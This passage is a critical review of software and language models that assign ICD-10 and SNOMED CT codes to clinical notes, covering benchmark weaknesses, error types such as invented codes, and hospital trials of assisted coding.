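Scores fall when a program has to find diagnoses in a whole note and choose from thousands of ICD-10 codes. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025, with 296 experiments in total. In experiments with more than 1,000 full codes, the best conventional neural networks reached a micro-F1 of 0.74 but a macro-F1 of 0.56. Macro-F1 was lower for every type of model.

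Many of the studies made the task easier. About a third of the results covered only a restricted set of codes, such as the most frequent ones, and a fifth used shortened codes. Experiments with 100 codes or fewer were the largest single group. A high F1 on the 50 most common codes is no evidence that a program can do a hospital coder's job, because the coder must also assign the other codes.

The reference codes are another weakness. Many experiments used the public MIMIC hospital records, in which the codes cover the patient's entire stay, but the program may be given only some of the notes, so even one that read them perfectly would miss codes. Tangudomkit and colleagues also found that most studies used data from a single site, and 87.5% had not gone beyond the research stage. De Almeida and colleagues cite a 2023 replication by Edin and colleagues, which found that earlier papers had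 often overstated their gains, partly by miscalculating macro-F1.

The language models in the review scored low, but researchers had often tested them without training them on the task and with few or no examples. The programs they were compared with had been trained on thousands of coded notes, so the difference in scores reflects training more than the limits of language models.

Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, built a cleaner test. Two experts coded each of 207 outpatient notes in ICD-10-CM, and an arbiter settled their disagreements. The researchers tested the programs on 120 of the notes, and the programs had to choose from about 72,000 billable codes.

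They also measured near misses by prefix matching. ICD-10-CM codes get longer as they get more specific, so removing the end of a code gives a broader category. M62.830 is a muscle spasm of the back, M62.83 is any muscle spasm and M62.8 covers other specified muscle disorders. A "prefix-1" match requires the program's code to agree with the reference code one level above the full code, and a "prefix-2" match two levels above.

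The table gives F1 scores as percentages for models that received a one-line instruction. The language models date from 2024, and PLM-ICD is a specialised program from 2022.

| Model | Exact | Prefix-1 | Prefix-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 43.0 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35.3 | 42.8 | 45.4 |
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 35.0 | 38.4 |

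Most of the points that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost were due to codes in the wrong part of the classification, missing codes and unnecessary codes. The models tended to add codes, for instance for a symptom that another diagnosis already explained. Near misses were also a substantial share of the errors, as Yuan and colleagues report, but giving credit for them through prefix-2 matching recovers only about a fifth of the points Claude lost.

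The instructions affected scores as much as the choice of model did. Adding detailed rules and a request to reason step by step raised the exact-match score of the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 39.8 to 55.6, but lowered Claude 3 Haiku's from 41.6 to 27.2. A benchmark that gives every model the same prompt may therefore rank them in the wrong order.

### One output, three scores

Software that suggests codes to a person is often scored more leniently, with a success counted if the right code is among its first five suggestions. The example below shows how much the choice of measure matters. The note is invented, but the wrong codes are ones that Yuan and colleagues use to illustrate language models' mistakes. The correct code is assumed to be among the program's top five suggestions each time.

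| Diagnosis | Correct code | Program's first choice | Exact | Prefix-1 | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle spasm of the back | M62.830 | M62.830 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pain in the left knee | M25.562 | M25.561 (right knee) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hypertensive heart disease without heart failure | I11.9 | I11.0 (with heart failure) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Displaced disc in the spine | M51.27 | R26.2 (difficulty walking) | No | No | Yes |
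| Score | | | 25% | 75% | 100% |

Each score suits a different use. The exact score matters if the program files its codes without review. The top-five score matters if a coder picks from the list, though the coder must still pick the right code. The prefix score is suitable for counting patients by broad category.

Prefix matching can also hide serious errors. The program's code for the third diagnosis records heart failure, which the note rules out, but it counts as a prefix-1 match because the two codes share a parent. The error on the second line would record the pain in the wrong knee. Someone planning an operation would rather have a vague code for knee pain than a precise code for the wrong side.

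SNO-PI's search program shows the same effect in real data. For concepts that were in the training notes, its ten candidates included the annotators' choice for 97% of mentions, but it ranked that choice first for fewer than 30%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 97% figure, even though a hospital that let the software code automatically would get the annotators' choice less than 30% of the time.

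### Checking codes with a second pass

If a program often picks a code close to the right one, checking the neighbouring codes might correct the error. Yuan and colleagues tested this in three steps. A model first codes the note. A program then looks up related codes in the official ICD-10-CM tables, including those that share a parent or grandparent with the model's code. Finally, a language model rereads the note with the candidates' descriptions and picks the best code. In one case, this second pass changed the code from pain in the right knee to pain in the left knee, which matched the note.

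The table gives exact-match F1 before and after the check. The last column shows what a perfect checker would have achieved with the same candidates.

| First model | Before | After | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version, detailed prompt) | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |

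The second-pass check helped the weaker models but made almost no difference to the better ones. The paper's introduction mentions a gain of up to 16 points for Claude 3 Haiku, but 15.3 of these came from fine-tuning the model on 67 coded notes and only 0.7 from the check.

A checker can also replace a correct code with a wrong one. When Yuan and colleagues gave the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the related codes, always including the correct one, it chose correctly 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to improve a first pass that is usually wrong, but a better first pass has fewer errors to fix and more correct codes that the checker might change. A better checker would help, but even a perfect one would leave the best system at 67.3 (last column), because many of the missing codes are not closely related to any code the first model suggested.

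### Comparing benchmark scores with people

A low benchmark score may still be close to what clinicians achieve. In a study by Horsky and colleagues, cited by De Almeida and colleagues, 23 clinicians coded simulated cases. Only about half of the codes they entered were appropriate, and they often left out secondary diagnoses. A program with an F1 of 0.55 on outpatient notes might code worse than a professional coder but as well as a busy doctor.

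To compare software with human coders, researchers would have to give people the same texts without the reference codes and score them by the same method. The Salford study did this for a dictionary program, and Hartka and colleagues did it for emergency diagnoses. In both, doctors did better than the software on exact codes. Agreement between annotators, such as the 0.85 in the SNOMED CT contest, is a poor substitute for this test because it uses a different measure. Mount Sinai's blinded comparison favoured the software, but it covered only the main diagnosis. In February 2026, de Almeida and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence that fully autonomous systems could outperform human coders.

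The choice of test texts can change a score by more than the gap between people and software at Salford. *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* describes models trained to assign billing codes to radiology reports. Their F1 was 88.6% on the full validation set, which was mostly routine reports, and 70.3% on a smaller sample chosen to be harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only a few examples, reached 58.2% on the harder sample. GPT-5 scored 89.5%, but on a simplified set. These results are for billing codes, not diagnoses, but a hospital's diagnoses also include many routine ones that raise the average score.

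The other reason for caution is that the language models scored in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and many from 2023 or 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the low scores are weak evidence about what current models can do. Problems in the tests will still affect better models, which will lose points, for example, if they code "stable" more sensibly than the annotators did.

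## The mistakes coding software makes

Two programs with the same score can make very different mistakes. One may write codes that aren't in the terminology, which software can reject automatically. Another may use a valid code to record a lung disease that the patient doesn't have, and nobody will notice without rereading the letter.

### Misread words

One line in the Salford letters was "STEMI (November 2012) - severe occlusion RAD stented, moderate LAD and moderate circumflex disease". A STEMI is a serious kind of heart attack, and the rest of the line describes blocked or narrowed heart arteries. The panel and both doctors gave the line one code, for the heart attack. Concept Tagger returned the same code but added "reactive airway disease" and "coronary artery stenosis".

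"RAD" often stands for reactive airway disease, a condition similar to asthma. In this line it must refer to an artery, because it has a stent and the line also mentions two other arteries. The doctors could work this out from the neighbouring words, but a program that looks up each phrase separately cannot. It will probably make the same mistake whenever a letter uses the abbreviation this way.

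The code for stenosis, or narrowing, is harder to judge. Del-Pinto and colleagues use the line to ask what a coder should leave out because another code already includes it. A heart attack usually implies a blocked artery, but its code doesn't record the moderate disease in two other arteries that the line mentions. If the panel had accepted the stenosis code, the software would have made one mistake here instead of two.

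Language models consider context more, but they can also confuse similar terms. In one note, a model tested by Yuan and colleagues mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a test for diabetes, and gave the patient a diabetes code.

### Codes that are too broad

For "shoulder tendonitis", Concept Tagger chose the broader code for any disorder of a tendon in the shoulder region. SNOMED CT has a concept for shoulder tendinitis, so the fault was in the matching. Del-Pinto and colleagues don't explain the error, but the letter used the spelling "tendonitis" and the concept's name uses "tendinitis", so the dictionary may have lacked the letter's spelling. If so, the company could prevent the error for every future patient by adding one entry.

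### Several diagnoses on one line

Concept Tagger matched the panel exactly on 77% of single-finding lines but on none of its 20 multi-finding lines. If it had coded each part of a longer line as accurately as a single finding, it would have got 59% of two-finding lines and 46% of three-finding lines completely right. Some of the 20 were simple lines to which it had added codes, but lines that really contain several findings also pose a problem that short ones don't.

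The coder first has to decide how many diagnoses a line contains. One Salford line names a psoriatic joint disease and then, in brackets, inflammation in the sole and heel, swelling of the heel bone and a "good response to Kenalog", a steroid. The conditions in brackets could be separate diagnoses or features of the joint disease, and the response to the drug is neither. A program that codes every phrase it recognises may add extra codes, while one that looks for the best single match will leave conditions out. Making a program more cautious removes some extra codes but also makes it miss some correct ones. People have the same difficulty, and Del-Pinto and colleagues suggest in their preprint that a human coder may ignore some of the conditions in such a line.

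Yuan and colleagues prefer extra codes to missing ones because a human coder can delete an unnecessary code more easily than spot an omission, but this reasoning applies only if someone checks the codes.

Software also misses conditions that are plainly stated. In *Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records*, a pilot study for rare disease registries, a program gave no code for chronic lumbago (low back pain) although the record named it.

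Omissions were the most common error in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, which sorted 364 errors by type. The models had to list the codes that define a condition or treatment for studies of drug effects, which is a different task from coding a patient's diagnosis. In 74% of the errors, the models omitted a code that the experts had included, and in 17% they used a different coding system. Codes that were too broad made up 2.5% of the errors, and malformed or non-existent codes made up 1.4%.

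### Negation, uncertainty, history and side

The Salford scores ignore qualifiers, so most of the evidence on these errors comes from related tasks.

Programs that match text to terms by similarity are prone to errors with negation, because "no fever" looks very much like "fever". *NSIDDx (2026)*, which describes a system for suggesting diagnoses, reports 26 cases in which the software turned a symptom that the patient had denied into a positive finding. "DENIED: hemoptysis" became hemoptysis (coughing up blood), and "No remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance. The system used a vocabulary of symptoms and signs instead of SNOMED CT. *Hybrid-Code v2 (2025)* gives a similar example for ICD-10, in which an older language model, ClinicalBERT, codes "No evidence of pulmonary embolism on CT scan" as a pulmonary embolism. That sentence was invented to illustrate the error,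 so it doesn't show how common the error is.

Newer models can read such sentences correctly. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports? (2026)* tested whether a model called Jev could tell if a statement agreed with a radiology report. Jev was right on all 22 items with a direct negation, all 16 about uncertainty and all 15 about left and right. It failed on a double negative, "no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion". The test was small, with 131 items, and the researchers corrected four of them after the first run.

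Software can also interpret a phrase such as "possible pneumonia" correctly but misapply the rules on whether to code it. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested often coded suspected conditions, which US rules forbid for outpatients. Their common near misses included mixing up left and right.

The Salford heart attack line also shows the problem with coding past illnesses. The letters date from 2013 to 2017 and the heart attack from November 2012, yet the panel, both doctors and the software used the code for an acute heart attack. Without a date beside it, that code looks like a new event. There seems to be no good count of how often software records past illnesses as current ones.

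### Codes that don't exist

Language models that write codes from memory sometimes invent them. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, measured how often this happens with SNOMED CT codes. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on the 272 discharge summaries from the Entity Linking Challenge, 68 of which were reserved for testing.

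The researchers tested each model in four settings. In the simplest, they supplied the phrases and the model only had to write the codes. In two others, the model also had to find the phrases, and in one of these it had to give their exact positions in the text. In the last, the model found the phrases, a search program retrieved five candidate concepts for each, and the model chose one.

The table gives the share of all codes written that did not exist in the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT. The share of distinct codes that did not exist is in brackets.

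| Setting | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 14% (34%) | 19% (53%) | 14% (38%) |
| Model finds phrases | 11% (25%) | 18% (35%) | 14% (28%) |
| Model finds phrases and positions | 14% (42%) | 19% (55%) | 12% (19%) |
| Model chooses from search results | 0.003% (0.02%) | 0.003% (0.02%) | 0% (0%) |

When the models had no search results, 11% to 19% of all the codes they wrote did not exist. Counting each distinct code only once raises the share to between 19% and 55%, because the models used real codes repeatedly but wrote most invented ones only once or a few times.

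All three models invented codes most often for short laboratory abbreviations, such as "MCV" and "MCH", two measurements of red blood cells, and "AnGap", the balance of salts in the blood. A real code was usually available. When the models found the phrases themselves, at least half of the 100 phrases with the most invented codes also appeared in the reference labels with a real code. GPT-5.2 sometimes switched to LOINC, a separate vocabulary for tests and measurements. For "MCV" it sometimes gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code, and sometimes 33728-7, the LOINC code for tumour size.

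A model might invent fewer codes for diagnosis lists because they contain few laboratory results, but Born and colleagues give no separate rate for diagnoses. They found that rare concepts were hardly more likely than common ones to lead to invented codes, so a hospital can't avoid the problem by using a model only for common diseases.

The instructions may have encouraged some guessing, because when the researchers supplied the phrases, the models had to write a number for each one. But the models invented codes about as often when they were asked for positions and could enter a row of zeros if unsure.

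Other studies also found that models invented codes. *MTDiag (2026)* reports that MedGemma, Google's medical language model, invented identifiers for the UMLS, which includes SNOMED CT. In a small test of ICD-10 coding in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information (2026)*, a model wrote Z99.999W, which looks like a code but isn't one.

### The check digit

SNOMED CT identifiers end in a check digit that protects against typing errors. In 22298006, the code for a heart attack, the check digit is 6, which is calculated from all the digits before it. The two digits before the 6 show what kind of item the number identifies, in this case a concept.

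A computer checks a number from right to left. It replaces each digit with another according to its position, then uses a fixed table to combine the new digit with a running total, which must end at 0. For 22298006, the total goes 6, 5, 0, 2, 2, 5, 1, 0. If a typist swaps the 9 and the 8, the total goes 6, 5, 0, 7, 0, 8, 4, 3, so the computer rejects the number. According to SNOMED International's *Check digit computation*, this method catches every error in a single digit and every swap of neighbouring digits, and misses 2% to 3% of typical typing errors.

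The same check catches most invented codes. A number made up at random has about a one in ten chance of ending in the right check digit, but the tables by Born and colleagues imply that only 1% to 4% of the distinct invented codes passed all the format rules. They conclude that about a third of the erroneous codes broke the rules, which doesn't fit their tables. Looking up each code in the current release would catch the remaining invented codes. ICD-10 codes have no check digit, so software has to look them up.

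Neither test detects a real code for the wrong disease. Concept Tagger's code for reactive airway disease, 991000119106, passes the check because it is a genuine identifier.

### Real codes that are wrong

Real but wrong codes were a larger problem than invented ones. The table shows what happened when the researchers supplied the phrases.

| | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code as the reference | 45% | 39% | 30% |
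| Different but real code | 41% | 42% | 56% |
| Non-existent code | 14% | 19% | 14% |

A filter that removed every non-existent code would catch only a fifth to a third of the codes that differed from the reference. Some of the other differing codes were probably defensible, since the reference gives only one code per phrase.

Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes that the models wrote without search results were outdated. SNOMED CT keeps retired codes in its files and marks them as inactive, so they pass the check-digit test and any lookup that ignores this mark. Born and colleagues counted them separately from invented codes. Models probably learn them from old documents that don't mention which release they used. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial coding service that invented no codes, also returned outdated ones 3.5% of the time.

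Codes can also come from the wrong edition. National bodies and companies can add their own concepts to SNOMED CT, and seven digits in each such concept's identifier show who issued it. Without search results, each model mixed international codes with codes from between two and ten of these issuers. In one setting, Opus used codes issued by the NHS and by Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. An American hospital's system might not recognise an NHS code that a British hospital's system would.

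Counting issuers probably exaggerates this problem. Codes that passed the format rules but were missing from the US release made up at most 1.3% of distinct codes in any setting. A code's issuer also doesn't always indicate which edition now contains it. Concept Tagger's code for reactive airway disease contains Kaiser Permanente's number, yet Del-Pinto and colleagues could measure its distance from other codes in the international edition.

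### Choosing from search results

With search results, the models almost stopped inventing codes. Opus invented one for "leptomeningeal enhancement" (a sign on a brain scan), Sonnet invented one for "foot drop", and GPT-5.2 invented none.

The codes still matched the reference poorly. The models' overlap score, the challenge's main measure, was 0.05–0.09 when they found phrases and recalled the codes, and rose to 0.12–0.15 when they chose from search results. KIRI, the dictionary program that won the original challenge, scored 0.50 on the same notes. The models' F1 fell from 44–61% to 19–23% with search results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

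The search compared each phrase with the formal names of concepts but not with their synonyms, and kept only five candidates, so the right concept may often have been missing from the list. Many of the chosen codes were at least close to the right ones. When Born and colleagues gave partial credit for similar meanings, the overlap score for Opus with search results rose from 0.15 to 0.45, but this measure is generous because most medical terms resemble each other to some extent.

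Another solution is to use only the diagnosis name from the model and have a program look up the code. *Synthetic Hospital (2026)*, which describes a set of artificial patient records, discards every SNOMED CT identifier that a language model proposes and searches for the name instead, first by exact match and then by increasingly loose ones. This method found a code for 88% of diagnoses and left the rest without one. A missing code may be safer than a wrong one, but a search for patients with a disease would still miss those whose diagnosis has no code.

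### The test's limits and newer models

All the researchers who ran the test work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing program. They used that program to relabel the test notes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the new labels. The company's program scored 0.78 against the revised labels. Born and colleagues acknowledge that these labels favour it and present its score as an upper limit, not a fair comparison. KIRI also had an advantage over the language models, because the researchers trained it on the revised labels and gave the language models no examples.

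These biases affect the match scores but not the invention rates, which depend only on whether each code is in the release. The models also answered without extended reasoning, which had lowered accuracy in the researchers' trials. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the rate of 11% to 19% may be too high for current models. There seems to be no comparable SNOMED CT test of them yet.

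Search tools can stop models from inventing codes, but the models still choose wrong ones. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), Yock, Cao and colleagues let six models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, search the ICD-10-CM index, code tables and guidelines. Their system rejected any code that had not appeared in an earlier search, so the models could not submit invented ones. But only 36% to 56% of the submitted codes matched those the hospital had assigned. In notes about injuries, the models had looked up the full entry for 74% to 95% of the wrong codes before submitting them.

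The models also failed to search for codes they needed. ICD-10-CM has separate codes for an injury, its cause and the place where it happened, and a note may give little reason to look for the last two. Between 66% and 86% of the missing injury-related codes never appeared in the models' searches. The study used MIMIC records, so gaps between the notes and the hospital's codes may account for some of these errors.

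*Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) also used ICD-10-CM. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in these studies, on 110 outpatient notes that two human teams had coded separately. Opus had an F1 of 48% against one team's codes and 46% against the other's. When the researchers added a description of the coding habits in each data set, such as how many minor conditions to include, F1 rose to 67.5% against both.

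Many of the apparent errors were therefore differences in convention. The two teams shared 73% of their codes, which is equivalent to an F1 of between 73% and 84%, so Opus still agreed with each team less than the teams agreed with each other. The description of coding habits didn't help with hospital discharge summaries, where F1 fell slightly from 49% to 46%.

### How human mistakes differ

Human coders make some of the same mistakes. A Salford doctor coded "Mild colitis" too broadly, just as the software did with "shoulder tendonitis". The doctors also produced a few non-existent codes by mistyping, a mistake the check digit was designed to catch. In the study by Shing and colleagues, professional auditors judged 10% of one team's codes and 14% of the other's to be indefensible. They didn't audit the codes from Opus, so nobody knows whether its rate was higher.

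Software and people often make coding mistakes for different reasons. Clinicians tend to leave out secondary diagnoses, while language models coding outpatient notes tend to add unnecessary codes. In the German study of brain tumour operations, *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports*, surgeons most often made mistakes when coding the monitoring of the patient's nerves. Professional coders nearly always corrected these mistakes because the patient's file recorded the monitoring. The language models most often added a code for skull repair by mistake when a report described in detail how the surgeon had put the removed piece of bone back.

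Human coders can also make frequent and serious mistakes. De Almeida and colleagues cite studies of fractures in which the ICD-10 codes often disagreed with the clinical findings, in up to 90% of cases in some data sets.

A human coder's mistake usually affects one record, but a dictionary program gives the same wrong code every time the same text appears, so one wrong code for a common abbreviation can affect hundreds of patients. Such errors are easier to find, because a reviewer can check each common phrase once instead of every record. Language models are less predictable. Born and colleagues found that the same abbreviations caused trouble for all three models, but the invented codes varied, so correcting one would not have fixed the others.

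## Trials and hospital use

A hospital can guard against these mistakes by having software suggest codes and letting a person decide which to keep. Hospitals that use coding software usually work this way. National Taiwan University Hospital (NTUH), for example, uses a language model to suggest ICD-10 codes from discharge diagnoses and surgical reports to help its certified coders. Trials of assisted coding measure the coder and the software together, so they test that arrangement well but give only indirect evidence about how the software performs on its own.

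### A randomised trial in Taiwan

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13-week trial at Kaohsiung Medical University's hospital from October to December 2024. Ten certified coders, averaging 12 years' experience, coded real discharge summaries. An eleventh, who was close to retirement, refused to use the AI interface and withdrew.

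Coders rotated on a weekly schedule between coding manually and coding with help from one of three models. HAN is an older type of neural network that highlights key terms in the text. PubMedGPT-2 is a small language model trained on medical abstracts, and BioMistral is a larger medical language model. Coders knew when they had AI help but not which model provided it. The system timed each record from when the coder opened the coding interface to when they clicked to save the codes. The researchers analysed 10,688 summaries.

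Coders were faster with each of the three models than without help. The article plots the seconds saved in a chart, but its text only ranks the models by time saved. The table compares that ranking with the accuracy of the models' own suggestions.

| Model | F1 on test records from 2019–2021 | F1 on trial records | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.66 | 0.53 | Most |
| BioMistral (best version) | 0.80 | 0.78 | Second |
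| HAN | 0.53 | 0.22 | Least |

Time savings did not track accuracy. HAN found only 17% of the codes that coders assigned, and two-thirds of its suggestions were wrong, yet coders worked faster with it than without it. The highlighted terms may have helped them find their way around a record. But with a model this inaccurate, something other than its suggestions may have made assisted coding look faster.

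The change in uptake is one possible explanation. Coders used AI help for 37% of summaries in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. If they had rotated evenly between manual coding and three models, they would have used AI help for about 75% each month. Assuming they coded the same number of summaries each month, they did 68% of their manual coding but only 18% of their assisted coding in October.

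If every record took 22 minutes in October, 20 in November and 18 in December, with or without AI, manual records would average 21.2 minutes and assisted ones 19.5. The AI would appear to save 1.7 minutes per record despite having no effect. If records became harder towards December, the comparison would instead understate any real saving. The coders had used the same interface for manual coding since February 2023, so they were not still learning it, but their workload or staffing could have changed. Dai and colleagues did not adjust for the week and caution against interpreting their estimates as purely causal.

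Low uptake in October also suggests that coders may have chosen when to use the software. If they left it off for difficult records, assisted coding would look faster even if the software saved no time. The significance tests can't rule this out, and they treat the 10,688 summaries as independent although only ten people coded them. The trial also ended early because Taiwan changed to a new version of ICD-10-CM, and the early end left the rotation slightly unbalanced.

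The article doesn't compare the accuracy of the final codes with and without AI help, although according to its abstract the help saved time "while maintaining accuracy". Its F1 scores measure how well each model matched the codes that coders saved, often after seeing a model's suggestions. A wrong suggestion that a coder accepted would therefore count as correct. The trial is reasonable evidence that experienced coders can work with such software without slowing down, but weak evidence about how much time they save or whether their codes stay as accurate.

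### Long and short notes

A smaller trial in Norway and Sweden did measure the accuracy of the final codes. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people, mostly with more than five years' coding experience, to code 20 Swedish discharge summaries on a website. The software, Easy-ICD, covered only diseases of the digestive system and suggested five to seven codes for each note. A senior coder had written the reference codes.

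Everyone coded ten long notes and then ten short ones. A group of nine had help with only the short notes, and a group of six had help with only the long ones.

| | Group of nine | Group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes, median time | 270 seconds, without help | 121.5 seconds, with help |
| Short notes, median time | 119 seconds, with help | 101.5 seconds, without help |
| Long notes, accuracy | 62%, without help | 67%, with help |
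| Short notes, accuracy | 70%, with help | 60%, without help |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the software saved 123 seconds on long notes, or 46% of the median time. They found no significant difference on short notes and conclude that the software is most useful for long ones.

A difference in speed between the two groups could also explain these numbers. The group of six was faster on both sets, even without the software. Six of the nine people in the slower group were Norwegians reading Swedish notes, compared with one of the six in the faster group. If the slower group always needed 61% more time and the software saved 27% on notes of any length, the medians would be exactly those in the table. The trial can't show whether this happened or whether the software saved a lot of time on long notes and none on short ones.

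The accuracy results are easier to interpret because both groups were more accurate with suggestions. Across all the notes, accuracy was 69% with suggestions and 61% without. Even if the 300 answers were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the trial suggests that accuracy improved but doesn't establish it.

### SNOMED CT suggestions at a London hospital

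University College London Hospitals tested MiADE (Medical information AI Data Extractor), a tool whose job is much closer to coding a diagnosis list. When a clinician saves a note, MiADE reads it and displays suggested SNOMED CT codes beside the text. The clinician can add them to the patient's record with a few clicks or ignore them.

Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues (2025) report in *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* that the program MiADE identified diagnoses in 50 discharge summaries with 83% precision and 85% recall. In a simulation, it reduced the time clinicians needed to enter a problem list by 89%. MiADE checks whether the text rules a condition out, and if a patient denies having a fever, it can assign the code for no fever.

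In *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, McErlean, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave 85 clinicians access to the tool in real clinics, but only 24 used it to get suggestions. Some had forgotten the training or didn't know the tool was available. Others said it made their documentation take longer, although it had saved a lot of time in the simulation.

At first, clinicians accepted 155 of 719 suggestions (22%). The developers then removed symptoms and other findings that weren't diagnoses, and restricted the program to text under headings such as "Problem list". Clinicians accepted 274 of the next 356 suggestions (77%). But those 274 took about 45 weeks, compared with about seven weeks for the first 155, so clinicians accepted far fewer codes per week. Either the changes removed useful suggestions or clinicians used the program less.

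McErlean and colleagues estimate that outpatient clinicians recorded 23.7% more diagnoses per consultation after MiADE was introduced. Their figures for users and non-users cast doubt on whether the software caused most of the increase.

| | 14 clinicians who used MiADE | 26 who had access but didn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses per consultation, before | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Diagnoses per consultation, after | 1.03 | 0.81 |
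| Consultations with at least one diagnosis, before | 49.6% | 41.0% |
| Consultations with at least one diagnosis, after | 54.0% | 40.1% |

Diagnoses per consultation rose by 0.23 among clinicians who used MiADE and by 0.22 among those who never did, so something else at the hospital was probably increasing both. The share of consultations with at least one coded diagnosis rose only among users, which is better evidence of a benefit. Users entered only 12% of their diagnoses through MiADE. The researchers found no improvement for inpatients.

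### How much the coder contributes

Good results from assisted coding don't mean that the software could work alone. Chomutare and colleagues summarise a Taiwanese experiment by Chen and colleagues in which coders' median F1 rose from 0.83 without a program's suggestions to 0.92 with them, though they saved little time. The program's own best F1 was about 0.72, so a hospital that used it without coders could expect a score closer to that than to 0.92.

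Having a person check automated codes doesn't always improve them. *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study in China in which nine coders were given the same ten records. Some worked by hand, some saw only suggested codes, and some used a fuller system that also highlighted evidence in the text and retrieved similar cases. With either kind of help, coders took about 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30% to 40% less than by hand.

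Senior coders using the fuller system had an F1 above 0.93, compared with 0.72 for those coding by hand. Interns also did much better with the system, but their codes were still worse than the software's own. They must have introduced more errors than they fixed, by rejecting correct suggestions or adding wrong codes.

Nine coders across three levels of experience and three ways of working is an average of one per combination, so one unusually good or bad coder could have produced any of these differences. The result for interns is still plausible, because a reviewer who codes less accurately than the software has little basis for correcting it. This result matters most for hospitals that plan to replace experienced coders with cheaper staff who check the software's output.

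Few hospitals have let software assign codes without review. Chomutare and colleagues describe one Chinese system, reported by Zhou and colleagues, that assigned 160,000 codes over 16 months. It was about 100 times faster than manual coding, but its F1 score was only about 0.61.

### Records from another hospital

The most direct evidence on unassisted software comes from running it on real hospital records and comparing its codes with the coders'. Dai and colleagues did this at Taitung MacKay Memorial Hospital in eastern Taiwan without retraining their models. BioMistral's F1 fell from 0.78 on the Kaohsiung trial records to 0.64 at Taitung. Precision fell from 0.81 to 0.69 and recall from 0.75 to 0.59, so a larger share of the software's codes were wrong and it missed a larger share of the correct ones.

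Doctors at the two hospitals write their records differently. At Kaohsiung, they put most of the diagnoses that need coding in the discharge diagnosis section, and over half of the records also had a medical history, an operation note, a pathology report and an account of treatment. Taitung's records had far fewer operation notes and pathology reports, and the relevant diagnoses were more scattered. Many of Taitung's common codes also described a reason for care, which a coder often has to infer from the treatment plan.

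The software was trained on records written between 2019 and 2021, which lacked some codes. It never suggested Z86.16, the code for a personal history of COVID-19, because those records contained no examples of it. But missing codes can't be the main reason F1 fell, because it also fell from 0.92 to 0.76 on the 50 most common codes.

Differences between the two hospitals' coding habits may explain part of the fall. The software had learned from Kaohsiung's coders, and Shing and colleagues found that describing a data set's conventions to a model could raise its score considerably. Separating these differences from real errors would require recoding both hospitals' records under one set of rules.

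Accuracy can also decline at the hospital that supplied the training data. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases* that a GPT-2 model in an earlier deployment at Kaohsiung had an F1 of 0.67 on test records and 0.62 on live records from early 2023. A similar model scored 0.53 on the trial records from late 2024. The samples differ, so the passage of time is only one possible reason for the lower score.

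The live records in the earlier study were also unusually complete, because the researchers excluded 5,583 of the 15,756 discharges for having incomplete electronic records. They excluded another 7,541 that fell outside the payment scheme under study. A hospital has to code incomplete records too, so its accuracy could be lower.

### Routine cases in South Australia

The mix of patients can change a program's score as much as moving it to another hospital. In *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*, Malycha, White and colleagues (2026) describe CODEXA, a program for hospitals in central Adelaide. They trained it on 500,000 episodes of care and tested it on another 50,000. Its F1 was 71% on the full test set but only 58% without the kidney dialysis episodes.

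Dialysis made up roughly 18,000 of the test episodes. Patients return repeatedly for the same treatment, so the codes hardly vary, and CODEXA scored over 99% in dialysis units. The hospitals already code these visits automatically, so CODEXA would save coders no work on them. The 58% is therefore the more useful figure for a hospital deciding whether to adopt CODEXA.

Results varied widely around that average. F1 was 79% to 87% in focused specialties such as neurology, but 24% to 47% in psychiatry and for patients with several complex illnesses. CODEXA chose exactly the right main diagnosis in 52% of non-dialysis episodes. A hospital could use CODEXA for neurology and keep manual coding for psychiatry, but would first need to confirm that the difference holds in its own records.

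CODEXA is not yet in routine use, and its effect on coders' speed or accuracy is unknown. All but one of the researchers own shares in HeartAI, the company that helped develop the system. This interest would not encourage them to overstate how poorly the system scored for complex patients.

### Payment groups in Liège

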